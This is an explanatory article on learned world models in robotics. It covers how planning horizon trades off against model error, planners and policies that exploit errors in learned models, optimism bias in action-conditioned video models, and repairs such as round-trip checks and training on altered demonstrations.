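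The formula also assumes a finite number of states, and it can count a near miss as a complete error. If the model predicts that the puck will stop at exactly 1.000 m and it always stops at 1.001 m, the predicted and actual distributions don't overlap, so δ is 1. If both distributions have a scatter of 5 cm, the same 1 mm shift gives a δ of only 0.008. For smooth motion, the bound with L is more useful because it takes into account how far off a prediction is. The paper leaves continuous states to future work.

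### Shorter plans for poorer models

The safe horizon says nothing about what an agent gives up by looking less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, include this cost. In their setting, the task has a long horizon h_true, and the agent may plan with a shorter one, h. It estimates the transition probabilities from n samples of every state and action. With high probability, its loss compared with the best policy is at most

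R_max (h_true − h) + 2 R_max h² √( log(2|S||A||Π| / p) / 2n ).

Here R_max is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and p is the chance that the limit fails. The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, and the second is the loss from the model's errors. The second term again contains the squared horizon.

|Π| is the number of policies that could be best under some transition model, given the rewards and the planning horizon. An agent that looks only at the immediate reward has one such policy, whatever the dynamics. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 policies, and at a long enough horizon at least 256 of them could be best. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting. With more policies to choose from, it is more likely that one of them looks good only because of chance errors in the data. In the terms used above, a longer horizon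 makes both accumulation and selection worse.

They tested this on 1,000 random problems of that size with a true discount factor of 0.99. For each problem, they drew datasets of 5 to 50 short recordings and looked for the planning discount factor that gave the best real result. On average, the best discount factor rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65, which gives an effective horizon of less than 3 steps, compared with 100 for the true discount factor. Random problems probably favour short plans because the effects of an action fade quickly when transitions are random, whereas a robot crossing a room has to plan more than 3 steps ahead.

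The result also held for a planner with an accurate model but too little time to search it. On a benchmark in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, the best search depth increased as the planner sampled more trajectories. To choose the horizon, Jiang and colleagues fit the model to part of the data and test the resulting policy in a model fitted to the rest. This method came close to the best fixed horizon for every amount of data. It can detect chance errors because they differ between the two parts. If the model had a structural error, the error would be the same in both parts, so the test could not detect it, and more data would not justify a longer horizon.

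Learned models of simulated robots show a similar optimum. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a test that kept the trained model fixed and changed only how far the cross-entropy planner looked ahead. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, the return on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the usual 6. Some of this drop may come from the search itself, because the same number of samples covers long action sequences less thoroughly.

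Short rollouts rely more on value estimates, which can also be wrong. A method that stops after H steps usually adds the estimated value of the last state, weighted by γᴴ. At γ = 0.99, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.13 after 200, so a short rollout depends almost entirely on the estimate. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that short rollouts often end in states where training never corrected the estimate, so the agent can badly overestimate its return even if the model's dynamics are exactly right. The paper's method continues each rollout while the model's uncertainty stays low.

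## Plans and policies that succeed only inside the learned model

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent inside a learned model of a scene from the game Doom. Monsters shoot fireballs from the far side of a room, and the agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. The two networks described earlier learned from recordings of random play. The first compressed images into short codes, and the second predicted the next code and whether the agent would die. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a small controller entirely on these predictions.

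In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the predicted monsters from ever shooting. When a fireball did start to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, points out that fireballs in the real game do not work like this. This is an example of *model exploitation*, in which the optimiser finds behaviour that does well in the model and badly in reality. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that exploitation was easy here partly because the controller could read the second network's whole internal memory, much as if a player could see inside the game engine.

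Adding randomness reduced the problem. The second network outputs a probability distribution over the next code, and a *temperature* setting controls how widely the simulated game samples from it. At a high temperature, fireballs move less predictably and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason, so a trick that relies on one particular prediction works less often.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
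|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent acting at random survives for 210 steps in the real game, so the controller that was almost perfect in the model at temperature 0.10, the lowest tested, did no better than random in the real game. The best real result came at 1.15, although survival times there varied widely (a standard deviation of 556 steps). The gap between performance in the model and in the real game was smallest at 1.30, but the agent did worse in the real game than at 1.15. Scores in the model were highest at 0.10, so finding the best temperature required testing in the real game.

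### Planning in a latent world model

Many newer systems have no trained controller and search for actions directly. They do this in a *latent world model*, which predicts compressed states instead of images:

1. An encoder turns the current camera image and an image of the goal into lists of numbers, called latent states.
2. A predictor takes a latent state and some actions and outputs the next latent state.
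3. A planner tries many action sequences. For each one it runs the predictor forward and measures the distance between the last predicted state and the goal's latent state. This distance is the predicted cost.
4. The robot carries out the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, or the first part of it, and may then plan again.

An action sequence can get a low cost in step 3 because it leads to the goal or because the predictor is wrong about it. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) gives an example from a simulated pushing task. The cross-entropy method (CEM) found a plan with a predicted cost of 4.40, lower than the 4.75 for an expert's actions. As the predicted cost fell, the plan moved away from the expert's actions, and its largest action grew to 2.32 times the expert's largest. This is a single example, and a plan that differs from the expert's can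 still work.

### More search, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often the search ends in a plan that works only in the model. Using three published latent world models, they ran the current plan in the simulator after every iteration of the search, not just the last. The models predict one latent state for each block of five actions, and a plan has five blocks. The search method, CEM, runs for 30 iterations. In each, it samples 300 action sequences, keeps the best 30, and averages them to get the current plan.

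The clearest failure came from a model called DINO-WM on the Wall task, where an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. Its plans solved 56% of the 148 problems after 11 iterations, but only 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. With another model, LeWM, success fell only slightly, from 68% to 64% on a task where a robot arm moves a cube and from 80% to 77% on a second two-room task.

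Tian and colleagues observed selection favouring errors within a single search. They ran 50 candidates from a given iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10 on the Wall task, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By iteration 20, only 44% did, so CEM was choosing mostly on the model's errors.

The team then tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Some used MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which also samples action sequences but averages them with more weight on the better ones. The table shows, among the problems that the plan solved after at least one iteration, the share that the final plan failed:

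| World model | Task | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | 52% | 68% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | 14% | 32% |
| LeWM | Reacher (moving an arm to a target) | 47% | not tested |
| LeWM | Cube | 16% | 17% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | 7% | 7% |
| LeWM | PushT (pushing a block to a target) | 8% | not tested |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | 6% | not tested |
| DINO-WM | PushT | 0% | not tested |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | 0% | not tested |

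The two zeros are based on 46 and 50 solved problems, so a true rate of a few per cent is possible. The measure also overstates the decline somewhat, because it counts a problem as lost even if only one early plan solved it. On the Cube task, 76% of the problems were solved at some iteration, but no single iteration solved more than 68%. Part of the 16% therefore comes from borderline problems that were solved at some iterations but not others.

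### Bad plans with realistic predictions

Tian and colleagues tested several novelty scores, which measure how unusual a plan's predicted states look, as a way to catch bad plans on the Wall and Cube tasks. None worked well. They rated each score by how well it separated failing plans from working ones, where 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is perfect. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example got 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of the other novelty scores got 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

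These scores fail because the planner pushes the predicted end state towards the goal, and the goal is an ordinary state. For all but one of the failing Wall plans, the predicted end state was as close to the training data as a real image would be, but the planned actions would not produce it.

Limiting the planned actions to the range in the training data raised success on the Wall task from 39% to 52% but lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions had been outside that range, so the model's errors there were mostly about unusual combinations of ordinary actions.

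### Reading the actions back

The team's repair, the *round-trip check*, compares a plan's actions with the states predicted to result from them. A small network learns from real recordings to estimate which actions took the agent from one latent state to the next. During planning, it makes the same estimate from the predicted states. If a plan's actions total 10 units of movement to the right, but the predicted states change only as much as they normally would for 5 units, the planner adds a penalty for the mismatch.

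Two states five actions apart don't reveal the individual actions. On the two-room tasks, moving 2 units at the first step and moving 2 units at the fifth lead to the same place. The check therefore compares only the sum of each block. If g is the network's estimate, s(a_t) the planned sum for block t, ẑ_t the predicted latent state and H the number of blocks, the mismatch is

r = (1/H) Σ_t ‖ g(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − s(a_t) ‖²

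and the planner minimises

predicted cost + β · (σ_cost / σ_r) · r.

The ratio of standard deviations across the candidates puts the two terms on the same scale, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The check raised success on the Wall task after all 30 iterations from 39% to 76%. The final plan failed on 10% of the problems that an earlier iteration had solved, down from 52% without the check. A version that tried to recover each action separately reached 64% success, and a penalty on disagreement among five predictors reached 61%. On Cube, the check raised success from 64% to 79%. It added at most 3.1% to planning time.

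The check improved all seven combinations that had lost more than 10% of their solved problems, though two of the gains were small enough to be due to chance. It gave no significant gain for planners that rarely lost problems, and success was sometimes lower with it. With JEPA-WM on PushT, success fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the rate of lost problems before using the check.

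Pham and Bera's planner, LEAP, uses a second network to decode the last predicted states into quantities such as positions, and compares these with the goal as well. Average success over four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8% with the same world model. But LEAP also uses a different search method and starts its search from actions suggested by a network trained on expert data, so this comparison may account for only part of the gain.

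Tian and colleagues' results above are all for a single search with no replanning. When the agent could observe the result and plan again, CEM solved 88% of the Wall problems without the check and 89% with it. The published procedure for that task also stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans get worse. On Cube, the check still helped when the agent could replan, raising success from 70% to 81%.

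### Faulty labels behind the worst case

Much of the Wall result came from a mistake in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the positions stored with the images change by only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half the true change in the agent's position for each action. The planner then chose actions that were too large.

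Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, and CEM's success rate rose from 39% to 82%. On a subset of 50 problems, retraining reached 84% with the corrected positions but only 42% with the original ones, so the improvement came from the correction, not extra training. The model's error on held-out data had looked normal, presumably because that data contained the same mistake.

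This makes the Wall task a poor guide to how often planners exploit a model trained on correct data. The team did not trace the cause of the 47% on Reacher or the 16% on Cube. Using the check doesn't require knowing what the mistake is, and its 76% was close to the result with corrected data.

### Retraining on the planner's own trajectories

Ross and Bagnell's remedy, described earlier, is to retrain the model on data from the planner's own runs. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tried this with a planner that improves its actions by following the gradient of the predicted cost. They took the start and end of an expert's trajectory, planned a route between them, ran the planned actions in the simulator and added the true outcome to the training data.

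They also tried a second method, *adversarial training*. It changes each recorded latent state and action slightly, in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, and trains the model to predict the original next state anyway. This needs no simulator. The table shows success rates with replanning:

| Planner and training | PushT | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient planner, original model | 76% | 68% | 80% |
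| Gradient planner, retrained on its own trajectories | 76% | 88% | 80% |
| Gradient planner, adversarial training | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| CEM, original model | 92% | 92% | 82% |

Retraining on the planner's own trajectories helped on only one of the three tasks and did not reduce the gap between predicted and true cost. Agrawal and colleagues think the reason is the shape of the predicted cost. It has many small dips as the actions vary, and a gradient planner gets stuck in them. The new data left these dips in place, while adversarial training smoothed them out. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which has a separate term for the planner's own error that more data need not reduce.

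Adversarial training has a drawback, because it teaches the model that slightly different actions have exactly the same result. Performance drops when the changes to the actions are too large. The team has not yet shown that the method runs reliably and fast enough on real hardware.

Agrawal and colleagues also found almost no gap for CEM and suggest that it is more robust to model error than gradient planning. But they measured the gap on PointMaze, where Tian and colleagues found no lost problems either. The Wall and Reacher results show that CEM is not robust in every environment.

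### Policies trained inside a model

Reinforcement learning inside a model is also a search, and it can run far longer than the search for a single plan, but it can still produce policies that work. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) compared several methods on four simulated tasks with camera input. Dreamer, which trains its policy on 15-step rollouts in a learned model, beat a model-free method on all four, for example by 751 points to 495 on a running task. But Dreamer regularly runs its policy in the actual task environment and adds the results to its data, so its model improves in the situations the policy encounters.

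Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent mentioned at the start, did without this correction. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists it among systems that use imagined trajectories for planning and control. Its policy obtained diamonds in the real game, which takes a long chain of steps, without having practised there. Exploitation is therefore not inevitable in practice, even without new data. Dreamer 4's training recordings probably helped, because they showed people doing many of the things a good policy has to do.

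### Discounting rewards from unreliable video

Robots usually have much less data than this, and their video models may be biased towards predicting success even before any search. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to stop a policy from learning from such errors. Their policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. It first learns from one demonstration per task and then trains in a video model, which generates eight frames for every eight actions. A reward network uses the generated frames to estimate whether the robot has completed the task.

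HaWMPO adds a network that gives each generated clip an unreliability score H between 0 and 1. To train it, the team generated clips for recorded actions and compared them with what the camera had really seen, in appearance, depth and motion, along with a measure of image quality. The score then reduces the reward R:

R′ = (1 − αH) R

With α = 0.3 and H = 0.5, a success worth 1 counts as 0.85. The table shows success rates on three groups of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that stands in for the real world:

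| Policy | Spatial | Goal | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice in the video model | 61.5% | 48.2% | 36.3% | 48.7% |
| After practice, full rewards | 69.2% | 64.0% | 49.6% | 60.9% |
| After practice, reduced rewards (α = 0.3) | 77.2% | 61.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |

Practising in the model with full rewards produced most of the improvement. Reducing the rewards added another 2.8 points on average but slightly hurt performance on the Goal tasks, where a stronger reduction (α = 1) worked better and reached 66.2%. On the Object tasks, the policy with full rewards peaked at 54.2% after 120 training steps and fell to 49.6% after 200, while the policy with reduced rewards stayed between 52% and 53%. The drop with full rewards resembles CEM's decline on the Wall task, but it is small enough that it could be due to chance.

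In two tasks on a real G1 humanoid, the policy succeeded in 27 of 40 trials before practice and 32 after practice with HaWMPO. With WoVR, the method HaWMPO extends, it succeeded in 29. A difference of three successes is weak evidence that reducing the rewards helped.

The unreliability score agreed well with human judgements of 50 clips (0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is a random guess). Image quality alone got 0.31, so a sharp picture is not good evidence that the prediction is right. However, these clips came from recorded trajectories, and Tian and colleagues' results suggest that a score can become much less useful once an optimiser has selected the rollouts. HaWMPO's score may stay more useful than their novelty scores because it accounts for the actions, but the HaWMPO team did not test this separately.

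### Asking people which prediction is realistic

Another approach corrects the model itself without new data from the robot. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people two predicted transitions and asking which is more realistic. The question has to be about realism, not success, because someone asked which route is better might choose an impossible one. In one of the paper's examples, a wrong maze model lets an agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in 3 steps instead of 7.

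The training rule resembles the one that companies use to train chatbots on human preferences, but it changes the dynamics model instead of a reward model. If the current model gives two transitions the probabilities p_A and p_B, it predicts that a person will choose A with probability

p_A / (p_A + p_B).

With p_A = 0.2 and p_B = 0.1, this is two thirds. If the person chooses B, training raises p_B relative to p_A. RENEW's questions are mainly about transitions that start where the predictions of an ensemble of three models differ most, since a policy is most likely to encounter errors there.

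The team trained maze models on 500 transitions per network and then used 1,600 answers to correct them. The table shows the share of transitions that each model predicted correctly:

| Maze size | Before correction | Questions chosen at random | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

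On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the original model, while random questions made it worse. But each answer carries little information. A model trained from scratch on answers to random questions needed about a million of them to match one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions.

The answers also came from a program that knew the true dynamics, not from people, who would make mistakes. The experiments measured the model's accuracy, not how a policy trained in it would behave. In a maze with 200 possible moves, a model with 97.2% accuracy gets five or six wrong. If it wrongly predicts even one gap in a wall, a planner could choose an impossible route.

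### Small gaps with short, light search

Spieler and Behnke's own method, Dream-MPC, shows much less sign of exploiting the model's errors. It uses a trained policy to propose five action sequences in the learned model, improves each with one gradient step, carries out the first action of the best one and plans again. Its main version looks 3 steps ahead and evaluates the model 15 times per decision, compared with 9,216 times for the MPPI planner it replaces. Because it searches so little, it has few chances to find the model's errors.

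Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns for a version built on Dreamer, which looks 15 steps ahead. The differences were small on a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They attribute this to the short horizon and constant replanning. They made this comparison on only one task, and note that models for other tasks may be less accurate. In a separate test of the main version, longer horizons and more gradient steps sometimes lowered the real return, which may be because the model is less accurate further ahead.

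Dream-MPC also subtracts a penalty when its value networks disagree. On a task with a simulated running dog, episodes with more disagreement had much lower returns. But adding the same penalty to an existing planner, TD-MPC2, lowered its average score on eight humanoid tasks from 761 to 166. Nearly all of the loss came from one reaching task, where the score dropped from 5,037 to 399.

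## Robot video models that predict success for actions that fail

Many robot video models are too optimistic even before a planner starts searching for a plan. Given a single sequence of commands that would make the robot drop a cup, such a model may generate a video of the robot placing the cup on a shelf. A planner that searches hard enough can also find a plan that works only in the model.

### How an action-conditioned video model works

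An *action-conditioned video model* takes one or more camera images and a sequence of robot commands, and generates the images the camera should record next. It is typically a latent world model, like those in the previous section, with a decoder that turns the predicted states back into images.

The network that predicts the next states often learns by removing noise. During training, the software mixes the recorded next state x₀ with random noise ε,

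x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε,

and the network learns to predict ε − x₀ from the mixture, the earlier images and the commands. To generate a video, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in a few steps. Different starting noise gives a different video, so the model can in principle show several outcomes for the same commands.

A robot video model may take commands as joint angles. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead draws the robot in each commanded position and gives the network these drawings, which lets one model work with several kinds of robot. General-purpose video generators take a written instruction.

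### Why training on successes is not enough

Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 recordings of a robot lifting a cup, and the gripper closes firmly in all of them. The model can fit these recordings perfectly by ignoring the gripper command and always showing the cup rising.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove a general version of this. If the data contain only one action π(x) for each situation x, then for every predictor f(x, a) there is another,

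h(x) = f(x, π(x)),

that ignores the action and fits the data equally well. A trained network won't necessarily ignore the action, since it may learn about other actions from similar situations. But fitting the data doesn't require it to.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call the resulting tendency to show success *optimism bias*. They describe the model's prediction as a product:

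p(video | image, actions) ∝ p_prior(video | image) × p_residual(video | image, actions)

The first factor describes what usually happens in such a scene, and the second adjusts for the actions. For example, if the first factor favours success by 99 to 1 and the second favours failure by 10 to 1, the combined odds of success are still 9.9 to 1, so 91% of the generated videos show success.

### MiraBench and the milk carton

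MiraBench, published in May 2026, tests whether generated videos obey basic physics, follow normal commands, and show failure when the commands should cause it. For the last test, MiraBench alters successful commands in one of six ways, such as weakening the grip, releasing the object early or tilting the wrist. A vision-language model then compares late frames from the normal and altered videos. If the object is in the same place in both videos in most of those frames, the altered video counts as optimistic.

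The team tested 12 model configurations, including these:

| Model | Tasks completed with normal input | Altered actions that changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14% | 48.7% |
| The same, after training on the test robot | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18% | 12.8% |
| The same, after training on the test robot | 92% | 12.8% |
| Wan 2.1 | 58% | 87.2% |
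| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100% | 35.9% |

The last two models received written instructions, and the others received motor commands. More training on mostly successful recordings made the smaller DreamDojo much better at normal tasks but worse at showing failure. The larger version did no better. A high score in the last column can reflect a poor generator, because a model that rarely completes the task will also rarely show success when the action should fail. In one Wan 2.1 example, even the normal video failed.

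In the benchmark's clearest example, Wan 2.2 was prompted to show a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton. Its video showed the robot lifting the carton cleanly. The carton looked right in all 16 frames that the automatic judge checked, so a check of image quality alone would have passed the video. Wan 2.2 received only text, though, so the example doesn't show how it would respond to motor commands that cause a failed lift.

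Yang and colleagues also assumed that the altered commands would fail, without running them. Xu and colleagues ran commands altered in the same six ways on a different simulated robot, and 1,196 of 1,680 still succeeded. Some of the videos that MiraBench counts as optimistic may therefore be correct, although the strengths of the alterations in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

### Repairing a model with altered demonstrations

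Xu and colleagues' method, CureWM, supplies the comparisons that ordinary demonstrations lack. It starts from a successful demonstration and has three steps:

1. Keep the commands the same up to a chosen moment, then alter the later ones at several strengths.
2. Run the altered commands in a simulator or on a robot, and record whether the task succeeds.
3. Train the released model further on these failures and successes together with its original data.

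Suppose a model predicts the probability of success, and its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. For one success and one failure from the same situation, a model that ignores the actions can do no better than predicting 50% for both, for a total penalty of 1.39. A model that uses the actions to predict a 90% chance of success for the one that succeeded and 10% for the one that failed has a total penalty of only 0.21, so training now favours using the actions.

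The main test used Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images and a value that should be high when the task will succeed. Its original training data for the LIBERO benchmark contained 2,000 recordings, 300 of them failures, so including failures had not prevented the bias. The team added 242 failures and 580 successes from altered demonstrations of one group of tasks, LIBERO-Goal. For comparison, they trained a baseline model for the same number of steps on only the original data.

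The baseline predicted success, meaning a value above 0.5, for 79.6% of 484 held-out failures from LIBERO-Goal. The main CureWM model did so for 30.2%, and three other training runs did so for between 37.6% and 43.0%. Only 53 of the failures came from demonstrations that were completely absent from the original data, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar demonstrations.

The table shows the change from the baseline to the main CureWM model. AUROC is the chance that a random successful action gets a higher value than a random failing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

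| Task group | Failures predicted to succeed | Successes predicted to fail | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 31.0% → 38.0% | 0.495 → 0.743 |
| Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 36.3% → 35.0% | 0.522 → 0.629 |
| Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 57.4% → 59.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99.1% → 99.4% | 0.483 → 0.493 |

### Less optimism or better discrimination

The table shows the least optimism on LIBERO-10, but only because the model predicts failure there for nearly every action, including 99.4% of those that succeed.

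Lowering a model's optimism doesn't necessarily improve the model. Suppose a model gives two failing actions values of 0.6 and 0.7, and gives two successful actions the same values. Subtracting 0.3 from every value reduces optimism from 100% to zero, but the model now rejects both successful actions and still scores them the same as the failing ones.

CureWM's gain on the Goal tasks is not only this kind of shift, because AUROC also rose. Compared with the baseline, the main model caught 239 more of the 484 failures and wrongly rejected about 84 more of the 1,196 successes. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does. Skipping a good grasp delays the robot by a few seconds, but attempting a bad one may break something.

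The improvement was uneven. For weak grips, AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86, but for shaking during contact it stayed near 0.5. For tilted wrists, the share of successful actions predicted to fail rose from 35% to 68%.

Xu and colleagues also tried labelling every altered demonstration as a failure without checking the outcome. On the failures used in training, this gave even lower optimism than CureWM (10.3% compared with 16.9%). But the average value for successful actions also fell, to 0.147, so much of the apparent improvement came from lower values overall.

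The generated images improved less than the values. On the first 231 test failures, the share of predicted images that were closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure fell only from 55.8% to 45.0%. Another video model, Ctrl-World, improved more in tests with a real arm that moved a cup. Over two tests with 15 failing sequences each, its success-like predictions fell from 27 to 10 out of 30. However, the baseline had trained on fewer distinct recordings, and both tests used a single task.

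None of this made the robots more successful. Average task success on LIBERO was 96.8% for the baseline and 96.6% for CureWM, both below the released model's 98.7%. LIBERO left little room for improvement, but on RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, one version of the training reduced success at opening a drawer from 28 out of 30 to 17. Longer training brought it back to 26. Choosing among several candidate actions by their predicted values also gave no statistically clear benefit.

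### Hallucination and gaps in the data

Optimism bias is one of several ways in which a video can look right and be wrong. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that such errors come mainly from situations and actions that are rare in the training data. They collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, trained a model on 200 of them, and distinguished three types of hallucination:

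- In *perceptual hallucination*, the encoder and decoder replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one before the model predicts anything. For example, the agent and goal in a new maze appear in the right places, but with the walls of a maze from the training data.
- In *action-marginalised hallucination*, the prediction hardly depends on the action. To detect it, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions between recordings. If the prediction error rises by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored.
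- In *scene-diverging hallucination*, something impossible happens during a rollout, such as the ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

A video model can show the arm moving as commanded and still wrongly predict that the action succeeds. In an example from Li and colleagues, the gripper misses an object, but the model shows the object rising with the gripper.

Hansen and Wang also tested three warning signs: how much a predicted state changes when the model decodes and re-encodes it, how much the prediction changes during the last noise-removal steps, and how much predictions from different starting noise differ. After adjustment for the amount of scene motion, each had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with rollout error over 9,000 held-out sequences. The third resembles ensemble disagreement and could miss a consistent bias, since the predictions of a model that always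 shows success would differ very little.

Better coverage helped, but only with the right data. The team fine-tuned the model on ten new tasks with 50 recordings per task, and then used it for planning. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Recordings used for fine-tuning | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Robot doing nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen where the first warning sign was high | 0.325 |
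| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |

Recordings of random actions made the reconstructed images far more accurate but made planning worse. These scores come from only three test runs per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The model has only 350 million parameters, and the team did not test it on real robots.

Xu and colleagues found a similar difference between kinds of failure data. They compared training on 140 altered demonstrations that failed with training on 140 failures from a policy's own runs, with the rest of the training unchanged. The average value for successful actions was higher than for failing ones by 0.124 with the altered demonstrations, but by only 0.014 with the policy's failures. The altered demonstrations share their opening actions with a success, which may make the cause of failure easier to learn. But the two sets also differed in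 when and how the robot failed.

### Learning about failure without running it

DreamTrue generates videos for altered commands without running them on a robot, which would take robot time and could damage equipment. A second network, trained on people's labels of defects in generated videos, scores the results, and reinforcement learning trains the video model to produce videos that score higher. On 160 altered command sequences, human judges found faulty interactions between robot and object in 48.1% of videos before reinforcement learning and 6.3% after it.

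HF-WM (Tu, Wang and colleagues, *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, 2026) takes a similar approach. It rewards videos in which the robot follows the altered commands and the physics looks plausible.

These rewards can rule out a cup that floats, but they can't show whether a weak grip would have held, because a video of the cup slipping and a video of it staying in the hand may both be plausible. Only running the commands shows which video is right, so DreamTrue's low defect rate doesn't measure how accurately it predicts success.

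### Testing a policy inside a video model

To compare several policies without hundreds of real trials, a team can run each one inside a video model. The policy receives a generated image, chooses commands and receives the next generated image. The team then counts how often the task succeeds.

Tu and colleagues present HF-WM as an effective evaluator of this kind, and *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier systems whose results agreed with real-world performance. The usual measure of agreement is the correlation, across policies, between success rates in the model and in reality. A high correlation can support a choice between policies, but it doesn't mean that the model's success rates are accurate.

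Suppose a video model shows success for every run that really succeeds and also for 80% of those that really fail, about the rate of the CureWM baseline on LIBERO-Goal:

| Policy | Real success rate | Success rate in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 98% |
| B | 70% | 94% |
| C | 50% | 90% |

The model ranks the policies correctly, and the correlation between predicted and real rates is exactly 1. But it predicts a 10% failure rate for policy C, when the real rate is 50%. If a customer accepts at most 5% failures, policy A would be approved on its predicted rate of 2%, although its real rate is 10%.

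The ranking is right only because the model misses the same share of every policy's failures. Suppose B fails by tilting its wrist, which the model always shows correctly, and C fails by gripping too weakly, which the model shows as success 80% of the time. If B really succeeds 70% of the time and C 50%, B scores 70% in the model and C scores 90%, so the worse policy looks better. Whether the ranking is reliable therefore depends on how the policies fail and which failures the model can reproduce.

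WorldFailBench tests whether video models predict success for actions that fail. In its main experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran five policies on 20 two-armed tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, which stood in for reality, and again in seven video models. They compared success rates, the kind of failure (choosing the wrong step or carrying out the right one badly) and the stage at which the task failed. They also ran the simulator a second time to see how much of any disagreement was due to chance.

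| Correlation across policies | Simulator run twice | Best video model | Worst video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.942 | 0.597 | −0.307 |
| Stage of failure | 0.903 | 0.095 | −0.123 |

DW05 had the best correlation for success rates but scored only 0.052 for the stage of failure. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of simulator runs and while placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would try to improve the placing, although the main problem was the grasp.

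Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that sharply reduce a policy's success. When they turned a bottle from −60° to −80°, one policy's success rate in the simulator fell from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven video models predicted an increase and one predicted no change. The other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

Across 60 such pairs of scenes, the video models underestimated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons. The team had selected pairs with large changes, so this doesn't show that the models underestimate every effect by as much. But these are the conditions in which a policy goes from reliable to unreliable, and a team that tested only in the video model would usually see a much smaller drop, or none.

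## Acting on a model that is known to be wrong

Fitting and testing leave some error in every model, so robots have to act on models that their designers know to be wrong. The four common defences against this error are to replan after each observation, plan for the worst case, train across many simulators, and use the model only where it is reliable.

### Replanning from fresh observations

The puck robot now has a table 1.5 m long and can push the puck again from either side after each shot. Its model still uses μ = 0.30 when the table's true value is 0.25, so every shot goes 1.2 times as far as predicted. The first shot, aimed at 1 m, stops at 1.20 m. The robot sees the miss and aims 20 cm back, but the puck travels 24 cm and stops at 0.96 m. The next shot stops at 1.008 m. The model is as wrong as before, but each correction cuts the puck's distance from the target to a fifth of what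 it was.

In general, each round multiplies the remaining error by

1 − μ_model/μ_real,

which is −0.2 here. With a real μ of 0.14 the factor would be −1.14, and every correction would leave the puck further from the target. Replanning therefore tolerates a lot of model error, but not an unlimited amount.

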